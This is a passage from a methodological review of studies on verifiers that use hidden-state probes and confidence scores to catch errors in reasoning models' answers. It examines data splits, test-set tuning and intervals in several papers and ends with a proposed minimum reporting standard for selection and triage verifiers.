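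| Unit of the split | Problem | Separate data sets | Separate data sets | Random 80/20 for synthetic data, unit not stated; GSM8K not stated |
| Main choices | Layer | No layer chosen; averages all layers | Tokens to average, share of attempts to discard, training targets | Token position, type of classifier |
| Data used for the choices | The reported test scores | Not applicable | Not stated | Apparently the reported test results |
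| Sign fixed before testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question-only baseline | Not needed within problems | Not reported | Not needed for selection | Not reported |
| Intervals | By problem, but with the merging error | Not reported | Spread over repeated draws from the same attempts | Not reported |

"Not stated" means that a reader can't check the point, not that the researchers made a mistake.

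The direction of the AUROC is not a concern in any of the four. Zhao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.444 and 0.458 for classifiers that they trained on one data set and tested on another. Direction-agnostic scoring would have reported these below-chance results as 0.556 and 0.542.

They don't say how they split the data into training and test sets, but a random split could inflate the result only if there are several solutions per problem. They discard every step after the first error, so each solution contains at most one wrong step. With one solution per problem, if a classifier remembered a wrong step from training, the test set would contain no other wrong steps from that problem, and the memory could only mislead it.

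The choice of layer in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* favours the probe over the confidence scores, which have no layer to choose. With DiffuCoder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and token entropy had 0.838. This comparison used 19 problems with five attempts each, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 to 0.08 at chance, so the choice of layer could easily explain the probe's lead. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored lower than the model's confidence despite this advantage (0.677 against 0.703). The paper concludes that probes have no consistent advantage over confidence, and correcting for the choice of layer would strengthen that conclusion.

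Zhuang and colleagues average their score over the last 100 tokens and discard the lowest-scoring half of the attempts before a weighted vote. They report accuracy on the AIME 2024 test problems for 60 combinations of such settings, ranging from 75.8% to 84.0%. Their main result with the same model is 83.3%, slightly below the best combination. The strongest competing verifier reached 79.1% with half of its attempts discarded, while all 15 of the 60 combinations that discard half exceed 80%. Choosing the settings on the test problems could therefore have increased the lead over that verifier but cannot account for all of it.

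Zhao and colleagues seem to have used the test results to make two choices about CRV. They compared graphs from before and after each step, and the "after" figures are identical to those in their main results. On the Boolean data, the AUROC was 0.759 after the step and 0.687 before it. A fifth of that data set contains only about 50 wrong steps, so the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 0.04. Even so, taking the better of two independent options that perform at chance would add only about 0.02 on average, and CRV's lead over the best baseline was 0.17. They also compared four classifiers and used gradient boosting, which did not have the highest AUROC on any of the three data sets.

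The best layer for Zhao and colleagues' baseline probes varied widely between datasets. For logistic regression it was layer 0 on the Boolean data, 9 on arithmetic and 0 on GSM8K, and for a small neural network it was 0, 12 and 0. Layer 0 is the token embedding, before the model has processed the text. Zhao and colleagues chose these layers on a small validation set, so the choice did not inflate the probes' test AUROCs, which were only 0.53 to 0.56. But noise in the validation set may have led them to choose poor layers, which would exaggerate CRV's lead over the probes.

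CRV's AUROC also compares steps from different problems, so differences in difficulty could contribute to it. Comparing only arithmetic problems with the same number of operators removes the most obvious difference in difficulty, and CRV kept its lead in that comparison. A stricter test would measure how often CRV gives the wrong step a higher error score than the correct steps in the same solution.

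Two summary rates from Liang and colleagues are enough to show that problem difficulty alone could explain their verifier's result. On AIME 2024 with the model Polaris-4B, accepting every attempt would be 79.2% accurate, and the model never solved 13.3% of the problems. These problems supplied about 64% of all incorrect attempts. Rejecting only the attempts on these problems would give an accuracy of 92.5% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 81.1% and 0.70 for the verifier. No real system could apply this rule, because it requires knowing in advance which problems the model will never solve.

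Their reranking results are better evidence because they compare attempts at the same problem. With a 1.5B model on AIME 2024, the top-ranked attempt was correct on 66.7% of the problems, compared with 45.0% for an average attempt. But with Polaris-4B on GPQA, the top-ranked attempt was correct only 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an average attempt.

In the headline result, the 1.5B model's accuracy rises from 56.7% to 70.0% when a majority vote uses only the 16 top-ranked attempts instead of all 64. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later published version, repeats this result in its abstract. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is an increase from 17 to 21 problems solved. Even if no problem got worse, a two-sided sign test on four improvements gives a p-value of 0.125, so one year of AIME cannot establish the result, though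 it is promising.

The same limit applies to the intervals that Zhuang and colleagues report. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 is 83.33 ± 1.57% over 64 runs, but every run draws from the same 256 attempts at the same 30 problems. By this report's calculation, the standard error from the choice of problems could be as large as 6.8 percentage points. The gain over majority voting was 7.9 points, or between two and three problems. The uncertainty in this gain could be smaller than the uncertainty in either method's accuracy, because both methods use the same problems, but calculating it requires results for each problem.

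### A minimum report

Researchers could allow all of these checks by releasing one row per attempt with the problem, model, label, score and test fold. For 500 problems with 64 attempts each, this would be 32,000 rows, which would take far less space than the generated text or the hidden states. The paper should state the unit used to split the data, every choice and the data used to make it, and when the score's sign was fixed.

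The other essentials depend on the verifier's job:

| | Selection verifier | Triage verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Within-problem AUROC with a fixed sign, and how problems are weighted | Pooled AUROC on the mix of problems expected in use |
| Sample | Numbers of problems, mixed problems and attempts at each | Number of problems and the share of answers that are correct |
| Practical result | Accuracy of the selected answer for a stated number of attempts | Share of errors caught at the planned review budget |
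| Baselines | Random choice, majority vote, answer length and a classifier that reads only the text | A question-only predictor and the difficulty-only ceiling |
| Upper limit | Share of problems with at least one correct attempt | All errors that the review budget could cover |
| Interval | Bootstrap over whole problems | Bootstrap over whole problems |

A selection verifier that uses hidden states should be compared with a text baseline, because the answer's text may contain the same information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.740 (0.636 to 0.831) on 73 held-out pairs of answers. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. The probe clearly does better than chance, but this comparison gives no evidence that the hidden states add information beyond the text.

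*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports the difference in AUROC between a probe and a text baseline on held-out problems, with an interval from resampling whole problems. It also reports the gain from adding the probe's score to the baseline's features, which better measures what the probe contributes when the probe and the baseline make different mistakes.

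A triage verifier that accepts or rejects answers also needs a threshold chosen on separate data, and papers should report its accuracy next to the accuracy of accepting every answer. Researchers who propose a verifier for both jobs need to report both columns.
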